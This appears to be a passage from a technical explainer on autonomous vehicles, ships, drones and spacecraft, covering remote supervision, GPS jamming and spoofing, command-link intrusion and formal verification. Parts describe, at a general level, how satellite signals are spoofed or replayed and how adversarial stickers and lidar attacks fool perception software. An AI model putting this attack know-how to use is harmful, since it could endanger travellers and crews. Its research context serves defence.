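| Sign of the fault | The scan no longer fits the map | No position, or one that disagrees with radar and chart | Too few satellites, or a position that disagrees with the inertial unit | No position, or one far from the predicted orbit |
| What still works | Cameras, radar, wheel sensors | Radar, compass, depth sounder | Inertial unit, barometer, perhaps a downward camera | Orbit prediction, star cameras, gyroscopes |
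| Position error after a minute | About 8 metres along the road | About 30 metres | Up to 480 metres | A few metres |
| First choice | Pull over, if the cameras show a clear lane and kerb | Slow down and stay in safe water by radar | Hold position by camera, then land on clear ground | Continue on the predicted orbit |
| If that is impossible | Stop in lane | Anchor, or drift and signal "not under command" | Hand control to the pilot, or descend at once | Enter safe mode, but first back away from any nearby spacecraft |
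| Response to avoid | Moving after a collision without checking under the car | Keeping full speed on an old position | Returning home automatically | Continuing an approach to another spacecraft |
| Whom to tell | Passengers, the remote supervisor and a recovery crew | Nearby ships, the coastguard and the supervisor ashore | The remote pilot, and air traffic control if other aircraft are near | Mission control at the next radio contact |

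## Supervision from a distance

Nearly every fallback ends with a message to a person elsewhere. How much that person can help depends partly on the signal delay, but often more on which actions the system allows and what else they are attending to.

### Watching, advising and controlling

People use "remote supervision" for three jobs. A watcher follows the machine's position and camera images and steps in if something looks wrong. An adviser answers queries sent by the machine's software, which then determines how to use the answers. A controller steers and brakes, leaving few or no decisions to the software. A watcher can miss a danger, an adviser can give a wrong answer, and a controller can act on outdated information.

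Companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States mostly describe their remote staff as advisers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its agents don't monitor the cars continuously but respond when a car requests information, and that the software can reject their suggestions. Aurora has a similar arrangement for its driverless trucks. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the company's specialists cannot steer or brake a truck, and that if nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

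Tesla's remote staff can go further and drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who has criticised the industry. Waymo is a borderline case. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo says they have never done this outside training.

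A remote adviser can be useful after a crash. The NTSB reports that when the Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's car in San Francisco had pulled over with a woman underneath it, without a remote agent checking first.

The labels are not always reliable. In 2026 the US Coast Guard tried out six 33-foot (10-metre) uncrewed sailing vessels on the Great Lakes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) calls them "remotely piloted 24/7". The Coast Guard's own announcement, *Coast Guard Great Lakes District set to use autonomous sail drones* (Lauofo, 2026), describes vessels with collision-avoidance software and people who monitor them and can take manual control. Remote piloting and monitoring imply different staffing and different ways to fail.

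### How far a machine travels during a delay

Delay matters most to a controller. The table shows how far each machine travels in one second and how much farther it then goes before stopping. The speeds are typical, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the drone at 5.

| | Speed | Distance in one second | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 35 mph | 15.6 m/s | 16 m | 17 m |
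| Delivery drone | 15 m/s | 15 m | 23 m |
| Large ship at 16 knots | 8 m/s | 8 m | More than 1 km |
| Perseverance on its record day | 0.026 m/s | 3 cm | Almost none |

A one-second delay nearly doubles the car's stopping distance but adds less than 1% to the ship's. A ship's supervisor therefore benefits much more from noticing the other vessel a minute earlier than from having a faster link.

The signal has to travel both ways, and the remote agent needs time to think in between. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels 4.7 metres during the round trip to an American centre and 7.8 metres during the round trip to one abroad. If the agent takes three seconds to understand the picture and respond, the car covers another 47 metres.

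Markey's report gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds for the companies that supplied a figure, and criticises them for setting their own limits. It cites a study by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But the senator's office acknowledges that no research has identified a delay that makes remote advice dangerous. If a car has already stopped and can safely wait, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters. The senator also asked how long a person takes to begin helping after a vehicle sends a request. That includes any time in a queue, so it could be far longer than the network delay.

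### Plans and limits for a rover

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. If it took 12, an engineer who tried to steer Perseverance by camera would see each rock 12 minutes late, and the command to avoid it would take another 12 minutes to arrive. At the pace of its record drive, the rover would move 37 metres in those 24 minutes.

The rover could instead stop after every step and wait for instructions. During the 4 hours and 24 minutes of that record drive, it would have had time for 11 exchanges with Earth, even if the engineers answered instantly and the radio link was always available. With steps of 1 metre, it would have covered 11 metres instead of 411.7.

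Engineers plan the Perseverance rover's days ahead of time. Each plan contains destinations, areas to avoid and limits on quantities such as tilt, wheel slip and driving time, and the rover stops if it reaches a limit. Engineers then study the data and decide what to do next. *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* (Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover's navigation software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The longest distance it drove without human review was 699.9 metres.

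NASA's earlier rover Opportunity shows why the limits matter. In April 2005 it drove into a sand ripple and hardly moved while its wheels turned far enough to cover about 50 metres on firm ground. Engineers took more than five weeks to free it. Afterwards they had the rover compare camera images during risky drives to check its progress, and stop if its wheels were slipping too much.

A slip limit stops the rover when its wheels slip too much, as a person driving it would, but someone has to set the limit before seeing the ground. If it is too strict, the rover stops over harmless sand and may lose a day, while a loose limit may let the rover dig itself in.

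### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so other drivers had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. After another driver passed, the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the driver behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

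The car was right to stop, but a human agent then gave it the wrong answer. As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only this preliminary account, which gives no probable cause and does not explain the agent's mistake. The NTSB is also investigating a similar event on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Both events happened after Waymo recalled its software to fix a problem involving school buses, and NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked, The Straits Times reports.

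It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received an old picture because of a slow connection, two possibilities Markey raises in his report. The staff without US licences work overseas, whereas this agent was in Michigan. The car was standing still in front of a bus whose signals stayed on, so a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown the same thing. An unclear image or a hurried look at it would explain the agent's answer better, but the NTSB doesn't say what the agent saw.

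The report makes a stronger point about the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive through a pedestrian it has detected, but when it asks a question because it is unsure, a wrong answer is much harder to reject.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the software assigns a 70% probability to the bus's signals being on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The chance that the signals are on and the agent says "No" is 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014. The chance that they are off and the agent says "No" is 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is therefore 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.294), or about 4.5%. If the software had started at 95%, the probability after a "No" would still be 28%, high enough that the car should clearly keep waiting, but there would also be much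 less reason to send the question to an agent.

Even a 4.5% risk is too high if children may be crossing and the alternative is a wait of perhaps half a minute. In a safer design, a "Yes" could immediately hold the car in place, while a "No" would release it only if the car's own cameras had also stopped detecting an extended stop arm. Asking a second agent would help less than it seems to, because both agents would see the same picture.

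### Three collisions on the water

A machine prompted the Waymo agent to look at the scene, but in two collisions in August 2024, the people responsible for small uncrewed vessels had to notice the danger themselves.

On 7 August a 16-foot (5-metre) autonomous vessel called VICAR 602 hit a rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* describes the Coast Guard's investigation. The test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off, so safety depended on a crew watching from a nearby boat. That crew had shrunk from three people to two, and the Coast Guard found that both were distracted. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact, which destroyed the scull.

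Switching off collision avoidance may be reasonable in a test, but it leaves the people watching as the only safeguard. A test plan that depends on them should specify who keeps a lookout at each moment and require the vessel to stop when nobody can.

Three days later, a 45-foot recreational boat on Lake Erie ran over a SeaTrac SP-48, a research vessel nearly 16 feet long that belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the NTSB's report, published on 27 October 2026. Only about a foot of the SeaTrac's hull showed above the water. The vessel was holding position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted beyond a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). It could not assess traffic or avoid a collision, and it had no horn.

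A pilot was monitoring the SeaTrac from his home. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the SeaTrac's cameras were off and that the waves were three feet high. The boat approached at about 20 knots, or 10 metres a second. Its operator had sixty years of boating experience but had not turned on his radar or his automatic identification system (AIS), a radio system through which vessels share their positions. The law doesn't require either on a boat of that size.

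The NTSB rightly called the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient for the area, but closer attention might not have been enough. He was supposed to be the lookout that the COLREGs require, but with the cameras off and no AIS signal from the boat, it's hard to see how he would have known it was coming. With a working camera and a view of 1 kilometre, he would have had just over a minute and a half to notice the boat and move the SeaTrac.

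The collision slightly injured the boat's operator and destroyed the SeaTrac. The NTSB made six recommendations. One, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), is that NOAA should match its monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, location and operating mode. This is sensible because a vessel that can only hold its position needs more human attention in busy water than one that can avoid traffic, even though "hold mode" sounds undemanding. The NTSB also recommended that the manufacturer make the vessel easier to detect and that the Coast Guard set national standards. The IMO's code doesn't make up for the lack of national standards, because it holds a master responsible only on cargo ships.

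A third collision happened in a wind farm off eastern England on 19 September 2025. The *Iceni Legend*, a 22.4-metre vessel with six people aboard, was taking staff to a turbine when it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel. X18 sank, and the *Iceni Legend* returned to port with a damaged bow that was letting in water. Nobody was hurt. The *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, records clear skies, a low sun and a swell of half a metre. Investigators considered how visible the vessels were to each other and how well they could communicate, but they have not yet published a cause, so it is too early to blame the remote supervision.

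### Vigilance, handover and staffing

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step a second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

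Remote supervisors have a harder task in one respect, because a good machine may go for days without an event. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people watch automation that usually works. Volunteers did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had only the automatic system to watch caught nearly all of the failures.

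The last result suggests that distraction causes much of the problem, which fits the cases of the Baltimore crew and Uber's operator in Tempe. But the sessions were shorter and failures more frequent than in real operations, so the result doesn't show that an undistracted person could watch a reliable machine all day.

Once people notice a problem, they need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 143 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, but they might also drive worse. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in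 a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. A remote controller may need longer still, because these drivers were already in the car and had only one vehicle to think about.

Supervising several machines adds the problem of dividing attention. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposes a simple estimate called fan-out. If a machine can work unattended for time N and then needs attention for time I, one person can handle about

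N/I + 1

machines. With N = 10 minutes and I = 30 seconds, the answer is 21. If the person also needs 30 seconds to work out what is happening each time, the effective I doubles and the answer falls to 11.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) made this kind of correction in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* by adding the time machines spend waiting in a queue, or waiting because the operator has lost track of the situation. In their simulation of several drones, the estimated capacity fell by up to 67%. Even for highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, it fell by 36%.

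*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel had to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16. The results also suggest that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

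The safe number of machines per person depends on how often the machines need attention. The limit of 12 to 16 applies to missiles that needed frequent decisions, and a person might handle many more taxis that rarely need help. The 70% threshold is still useful for planning, because it means that a control room needs spare capacity even on a normal day. Fan-out also depends on requests being spread out over time, which they were not during the San Francisco power cut.

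### Does the machine keep control?

The companies answer most of these worries by saying that their staff neither watch nor drive the vehicles. A lapse in attention matters less if an adviser only answers occasional questions. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, which would be alarming if they had to watch a screen for rare faults. Such shifts are easier to defend if the truck alerts them, though fatigue can still affect their answers.

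Waymo's staffing figures support the claim that help is occasional. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That staffing provides 11,760 agent hours a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride. If the cars average 15 mph, they drive for about 267,000 hours a week, so agents working without pause could attend to each car for at most about 4% of its driving time, which is far too little for them to be secretly driving the fleet.

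The same figures would allow about ten requests per ride if each took ten seconds, so they don't show that requests are rare. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that its rate changes quickly and that companies count differently. That is a good reason not to rank companies by this rate, but a regulator could still use it to track one company over time.

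How often people help is also a poor measure of how much they matter. In Austin, a single word from a remote worker sent the car past the bus. Waymo can truthfully say that its software controlled the steering and speed throughout, but a person made the critical decision. Philip Koopman has long argued that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and his *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) accuses Waymo of using careful wording to dodge the issue. He is right that the remote worker can determine whether the car does something dangerous, although "driver" is a misleading word for someone who can't steer.

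The distinction will soon matter more in law. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a statute that will regulate where remote drivers work and how they obtain licences, mostly from July 2028.

To judge the safety of remote advice, outsiders would need to know how often agents answer wrongly and how often the vehicle then acts on the mistake. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides produced one question and agents got one answer in 1,000 wrong, they would give 400 wrong answers a week, most of them probably harmless. The companies should be able to replace these guesses with real figures. Aurora, for example, records every session under the specialist's user ID and reviews the recordings.

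## Jamming, false signals and intrusion

Remote supervisors monitor and command vehicles by radio, and drones and ships also get much of their position data from radio signals. Someone with a transmitter can disrupt these signals without breaking into a computer.

Satellite positioning is especially easy to disturb because its signals are faint. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its signal on the ground is about as strong as if it came from a 500-watt transmitter radiating in all directions at that distance. A 1-watt transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the 1-watt signal arrives 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 times stronger. The format of civilian signals is also public, because receiver makers need it, and until recently the signals contained nothing to show who had sent them.

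### Lost, false and forged signals

Jamming masks the real signal with noise. The receiver stops giving a position, or its measured signal quality drops sharply, so the machine normally detects the problem at once and can start a fallback.

Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one. The receiver then gives a plausible but wrong position, and the machine can detect the error only by comparing that position with another source of information. Crude fakes are much easier to catch than careful ones. Off Los Angeles in January 2026, one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, an obvious error, according to Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys, who were guests aboard the superyacht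 *White Rose of Drachs*, used a more careful fake to draw it off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm.

Jamming and spoofing often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, who directs Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that jamming makes a receiver lose the real satellite signals, and it may lock onto stronger false ones when it searches again. Designers should therefore be more suspicious of a position regained after an outage than of one that was never lost.

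In an intrusion, an attacker sends commands that the machine accepts as its operator's. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep's mobile connection to disable its accelerator on a highway. The driver was a journalist who had agreed to the test. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A driverless car has the same kind of connection but no driver to respond to an attack.

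If every command carries a code that only the operator can produce, the machine can reject forged commands and report them. It can't detect an intruder who has stolen the operator's cryptographic keys or taken over the control room, because the intruder's commands carry valid codes. The remaining defence is to limit what any command can do. For example, a car can be built to reject any command that would drive it into a pedestrian it has detected.

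Commands can also go wrong without an attacker. In March 2025 a drone in Wales received a series of wrong control inputs and fell to the ground on its first flight with a new transponder. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch thinks the drone's own transponder probably contributed to the interference.

### How much interference there is

On the evening of 9 November 2026, satellite positioning failed for about 20 minutes over parts of the North Sea and surrounding countries. The Dutch air traffic control service said seven flights had trouble approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and named deliberate jamming as the likely cause, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). All seven landed safely with help from controllers. The Belgian service had received no reports.

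John Wiseman, an American data analyst, reconstructed the event from aircraft tracking data and found about 80 affected aircraft. Ta Nea's *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές GPS σε 140 επιβατικές πτήσεις* (2026) reports that his company, Hexbird, later put the number at about 140. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the Dutch one, because controllers hear only from pilots who report a problem, and airliners have other ways to navigate. A Russian convoy was crossing the North Sea at the time, but Hexbird says its analysis neither identifies the convoy as the source nor rules it out.

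Governments have been more willing to blame Russia for the interference in the Baltic. Fourteen European coastal states blamed it in an open letter in January 2026 and said all vessels were at risk, according to ČT24's *Čtrnáct zemí varuje před riziky v námořní dopravě kvůli ruskému rušení signálu*. Finland's vessel traffic service may have prevented eight merchant ships from running aground in 2025, when interference in the Gulf of Finland was persistent (Fintraffic's *Traffic’s Vessel Traffic Services prevented eight merchant shipping vessels from potentially running* (2026)). Ships also run aground for other reasons, so this count doesn't measure the effect of interference.

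Most worldwide figures come from companies that analyse ships' AIS broadcasts. One of them, Windward, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (PortNews, 2026). Such counts depend heavily on the method. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Windward found more than 1,100 disrupted ships around the Gulf on 28 February, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Lloyd's List Intelligence found 655 between the start of the war and 3 March. Both counts show that interference is routine in some waters, but they differ too much to support a rate per voyage.

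Known accidents are far rarer. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision caused by interference in 2025. Even in these cases, the cause can be uncertain. BIMCO, a shipping association, says only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after spoofing.

### A ferry on the wrong side of an island

One of the best-documented accidents after a lost satellite position involved the ferry *Marco Polo*, which was sailing off southern Sweden with 75 people aboard on 22 October 2023. At 2 a.m. an outdated GPS receiver set its date back to 2004, and the chart display and radars rejected its data. SHK's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the report of Sweden's accident investigation authority, found no sign that interference had caused the loss, but jamming would also have left the chart display without satellite data.

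Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all but did nothing else. The chart display had switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ferry's position from the last known one, using heading, speed and an assumed sideways drift. Only a small label at the side of the screen still showed this. The display assumed a drift of 2 degrees to starboard, but the real drift was 2 to 3 degrees to port. An error of 4 to 5 degrees takes a ship 70 to 87 metres off its line for every kilometre it sails. At 17 knots, this adds up to roughly 5 kilometres over the two hours the ferry took to reach the island of Hanö.

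The ferry passed Hanö on the wrong side in fog and hit a shoal. Eleven minutes later it ran hard aground and spilled heavy fuel oil. Nobody was hurt. An hour after that, the master was still relying on his display and telling rescuers that the ship was in water 30 metres deep.

The ferry had correct information all along. A second, working GPS receiver fed the AIS, so rescuers ashore could see where the ferry was. One radar showed it passing between the island and the mainland. The echo sounder could have warned of shallow water, but the crew hadn't switched it on. Software on an uncrewed vessel could do better than this crew by comparing such sources continuously, but not if it relied only on the chart display.

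Interference played a part in the loss of the survey drone that drifted onto a roof in northern England after its automatic modes failed. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) explains that the compass heading no longer matched the GPS heading, which the manufacturer attributed to signal interference affecting the compass. The drone detected the mismatch and would still have responded to the joysticks, but the pilot never used them. Investigators did not establish the source of the interference.

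### Misleading a car's cameras and lidar

Researchers have also misled the systems that cars use to detect signs and obstacles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a stop sign so that image-recognition software misread it in 100% of laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks made lidar software detect a nonexistent obstacle about 75% of the time.

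Defences can reduce these rates a lot. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that succeeded about 80% of the time against several lidar models. Checking whether each detected object was physically plausible cut the success rate to 5.5%. That result applies to the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows about the check may find one that gets past it.

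A single misread video frame is also unlikely to cause a crash, because a car films a sign many times as it approaches and may have the sign on its map. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on sign-recognition systems in cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested. One reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory, which makes a real sign harder to hide but could also preserve a false one. The systems only assist a human driver, so the results don't show how a robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map would perform.

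### Navigating without satellites

A jammer can't silence an inertial unit, but the unit's errors add up over time, and a gyroscope error grows even faster than an accelerometer error. Suppose a drone's gyroscope drifts at a rate ω of 10 degrees an hour, a plausible figure for a cheap one. After a time t, the software's estimate of which way is level is wrong by the angle ωt. It therefore mistakes a small part of gravity, gωt, for sideways acceleration. Adding this up over time gives a speed error of gωt²/2, and adding up the speed error gives a position error of

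gωt³/6

With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and ω = 0.0000485 radians per second, the position is wrong by 17 metres after one minute, 2.1 kilometres after five and 17 kilometres after ten. An airliner's gyroscopes may drift a thousand times more slowly, which would cut the ten-minute error to 17 metres, but they are too expensive for most drones. (Over longer periods the error grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the direction of gravity changes as a vehicle moves round the Earth.)

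Drift also limits how well an inertial unit can detect spoofing. If the false position moves away from the true one no faster than the unit might drift, comparing the satellite and inertial positions can't distinguish spoofing from drift. Many filters also use satellite positions to correct the inertial unit, so a false signal can gradually corrupt the estimate used to check it.

A machine can avoid that problem by using its surroundings to work out where it is. A ship can match radar echoes to a charted coastline, and an aircraft can match the height of the ground below it to a terrain map. Driverless cars that locate themselves by lidar also depend less on satellites. But these methods need distinctive features to match, and the open sea and flat desert have very few.

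People ashore can provide another check if they trust the alerts they receive. When a GPS malfunction brought the ship *Rosco Poplar* close to grounding on the Great Barrier Reef, a traffic operator dismissed an unusual grounding alert as an error, so the crew got no timely warning, according to ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*.

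In October 2026, Britain's coastguard agency advised mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, by sight and by the stars, PortNews reports. An uncrewed vessel needs software or supervisors that can do the equivalent. A test drone that strayed outside its permitted area over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 had no such backup. The AAIB traced the problem to a fault in the drone's navigation module, and the operator has since added software that can switch to other navigation sources.

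### Signed positions

Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation data since July 2025. A satellite sends a short code calculated from its message and a secret key. About half a minute later it reveals the key, and the receiver checks that the code fits. A forger learns the key too late to use it, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming or verify how long the signal took to arrive, which the receiver uses to work out its position. If someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late, the satellite seems 300 metres farther away.

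Ships' AIS broadcasts have no such protection. In May 2026 the IMO adopted rules that allow a more secure successor, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), from 1 January 2028. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), VDES adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. A receiving ship should then be able to check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.

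The rules let owners carry VDES as an alternative to AIS but don't require it, as DNV's *IMO MSC 111* explains. Autonomous ships will therefore receive unauthenticated broadcasts for years, and they can't ignore them because the vessels may be real. Authentication also doesn't show that a position is correct, since a ship whose satellite receiver is being spoofed will broadcast the wrong position with a valid signature. Other ships still need radar to check a vessel's broadcast position.

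### The only way to reach a spacecraft

A spacecraft's operators can usually reach it only through its command link. An intruder on that link could waste the spacecraft's fuel or turn its antenna away from Earth. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in 2011 that somebody had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice in 2008. Both times the intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands.

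The usual protection is to authenticate and number each command, so that an attacker can't record a valid command and send it again. But if a computer reset scrambles the spacecraft's keys or command count, it may reject its own operators' commands, and nobody can reach it to fix it. Designers can include a recovery mode that accepts a few basic commands with weaker checks, though an attacker would target that mode.

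Operators can lose contact without any attacker. In July 2023 NASA mistakenly sent Voyager 2 commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Engineers regained contact two weeks later by transmitting a correction at high power from a dish in Australia. The probe also resets its own orientation several times a year and would have done so that October. Such automatic resets can restore a lost link without weakening the checks on commands.

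An intruder who gets into the network on the ground can cause disruption even when the link is protected. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network for Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and sent genuine management commands, which the modems accepted. This disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe but did not harm the satellite.

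## Proof, simulation and runtime monitoring

Many of the faults described so far were in the design and could in principle have been found before the machine moved. Engineers look for such faults with mathematical proof and simulation, and add runtime monitors to catch what they miss. All three methods compare the machine with a statement of what it should do, and writing that statement is often the hardest part.

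### Making "keep clear of people" checkable

Formal verification means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively, that a model of a system has a stated property. A successful result can still be misleading, because the property may not be what people wanted, or the model may not match the real system.

Ordinary rules make poor properties for verification because they are imprecise. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learners find out what this means from an instructor, one special case at a time, but a programmer needs a specific distance.

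Take "keep clear of people" as a requirement for a small driverless delivery vehicle that moves through a pedestrian area at 2 metres a second. An engineer might make it checkable like this:

1. Put a number on "clear". The vehicle must have stopped before anyone is within half a metre.
2. Limit what people can do. Assume that they walk towards the vehicle at no more than 1.6 metres a second.
3. Work out when to brake. If the vehicle takes half a second to respond and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking. This takes 1.5 seconds, during which the person covers 2.4 metres. The vehicle must therefore respond at a distance of 1 + 1 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 4.9 metres.
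4. Replace "person" with something the software has access to, which is an object in the state estimate with the label "person".

The requirement is now "whenever an object labelled 'person' is within 4.9 metres, the vehicle brakes until it stops or the object is farther away". A program can check this at every moment of a recorded trip or in every state of a model. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe a monitor that similarly checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse.

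This requirement loses much of the original meaning. Someone who runs at 4 metres a second covers 6 metres while the vehicle stops, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. It also doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the software labels as something else. Uber's car in Tempe would have met this kind of requirement, because it never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

A vehicle that never leaves its depot also satisfies the rule, as does one parked across a wheelchair ramp. Engineers therefore combine safety properties (something bad never happens) with liveness properties (something good eventually happens). These can conflict on a busy street, because there may always be somebody within 4.9 metres of the vehicle.

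### The deadlock in NASA's Remote Agent

Engineers who have a good property still need a model to check it against. Fisher, Collins and colleagues argue in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that no finite model can describe the real world accurately. The software inside a machine is easier to model, and some of the best evidence for modelling it comes from the Remote Agent, an experimental NASA program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities.

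The Remote Agent ran many tasks at once, and the order of their steps could vary. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. A model checker visits every state the model can reach instead of running every order. The two tasks have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, although each variable they share multiplies that number. If a state violates the property being checked, the checker prints the sequence of steps that led to it.

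In April and May 1997, a NASA group used a model checker called SPIN on part of the Remote Agent's Executive, the component that carried out plans. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that it took them about 12 person-weeks to turn some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. SPIN then explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. The group found five errors, one of which only wasted effort. Another could make a monitoring task miss a problem:

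1. The task finds that everything is in order.
2. It looks at a counter, sees no new events, and decides to sleep until the next one.
3. Before it falls asleep, a new event raises the counter and sends the wake-up signal.
4. The task falls asleep, having missed the signal.

The group suggested making the check and the start of the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. It had achieved 70% of its objectives when its Executive stopped responding the next morning. Two of the Executive's tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce, because one had started waiting just after the event it needed had occurred. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had never triggered this deadlock. Engineers found the cause that day, and the Remote Agent achieved its remaining objectives on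 21 May. The engineers wrote a patch, but mission managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

The programmers had made the same mistake that SPIN had exposed two years earlier, but in a different part of the code. The 1997 study didn't prevent it because the group was evaluating the method and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole program. The faulty code was also written after the study ended. A proof or an exhaustive check applies only to the version examined, so engineers have to repeat it when the code changes.

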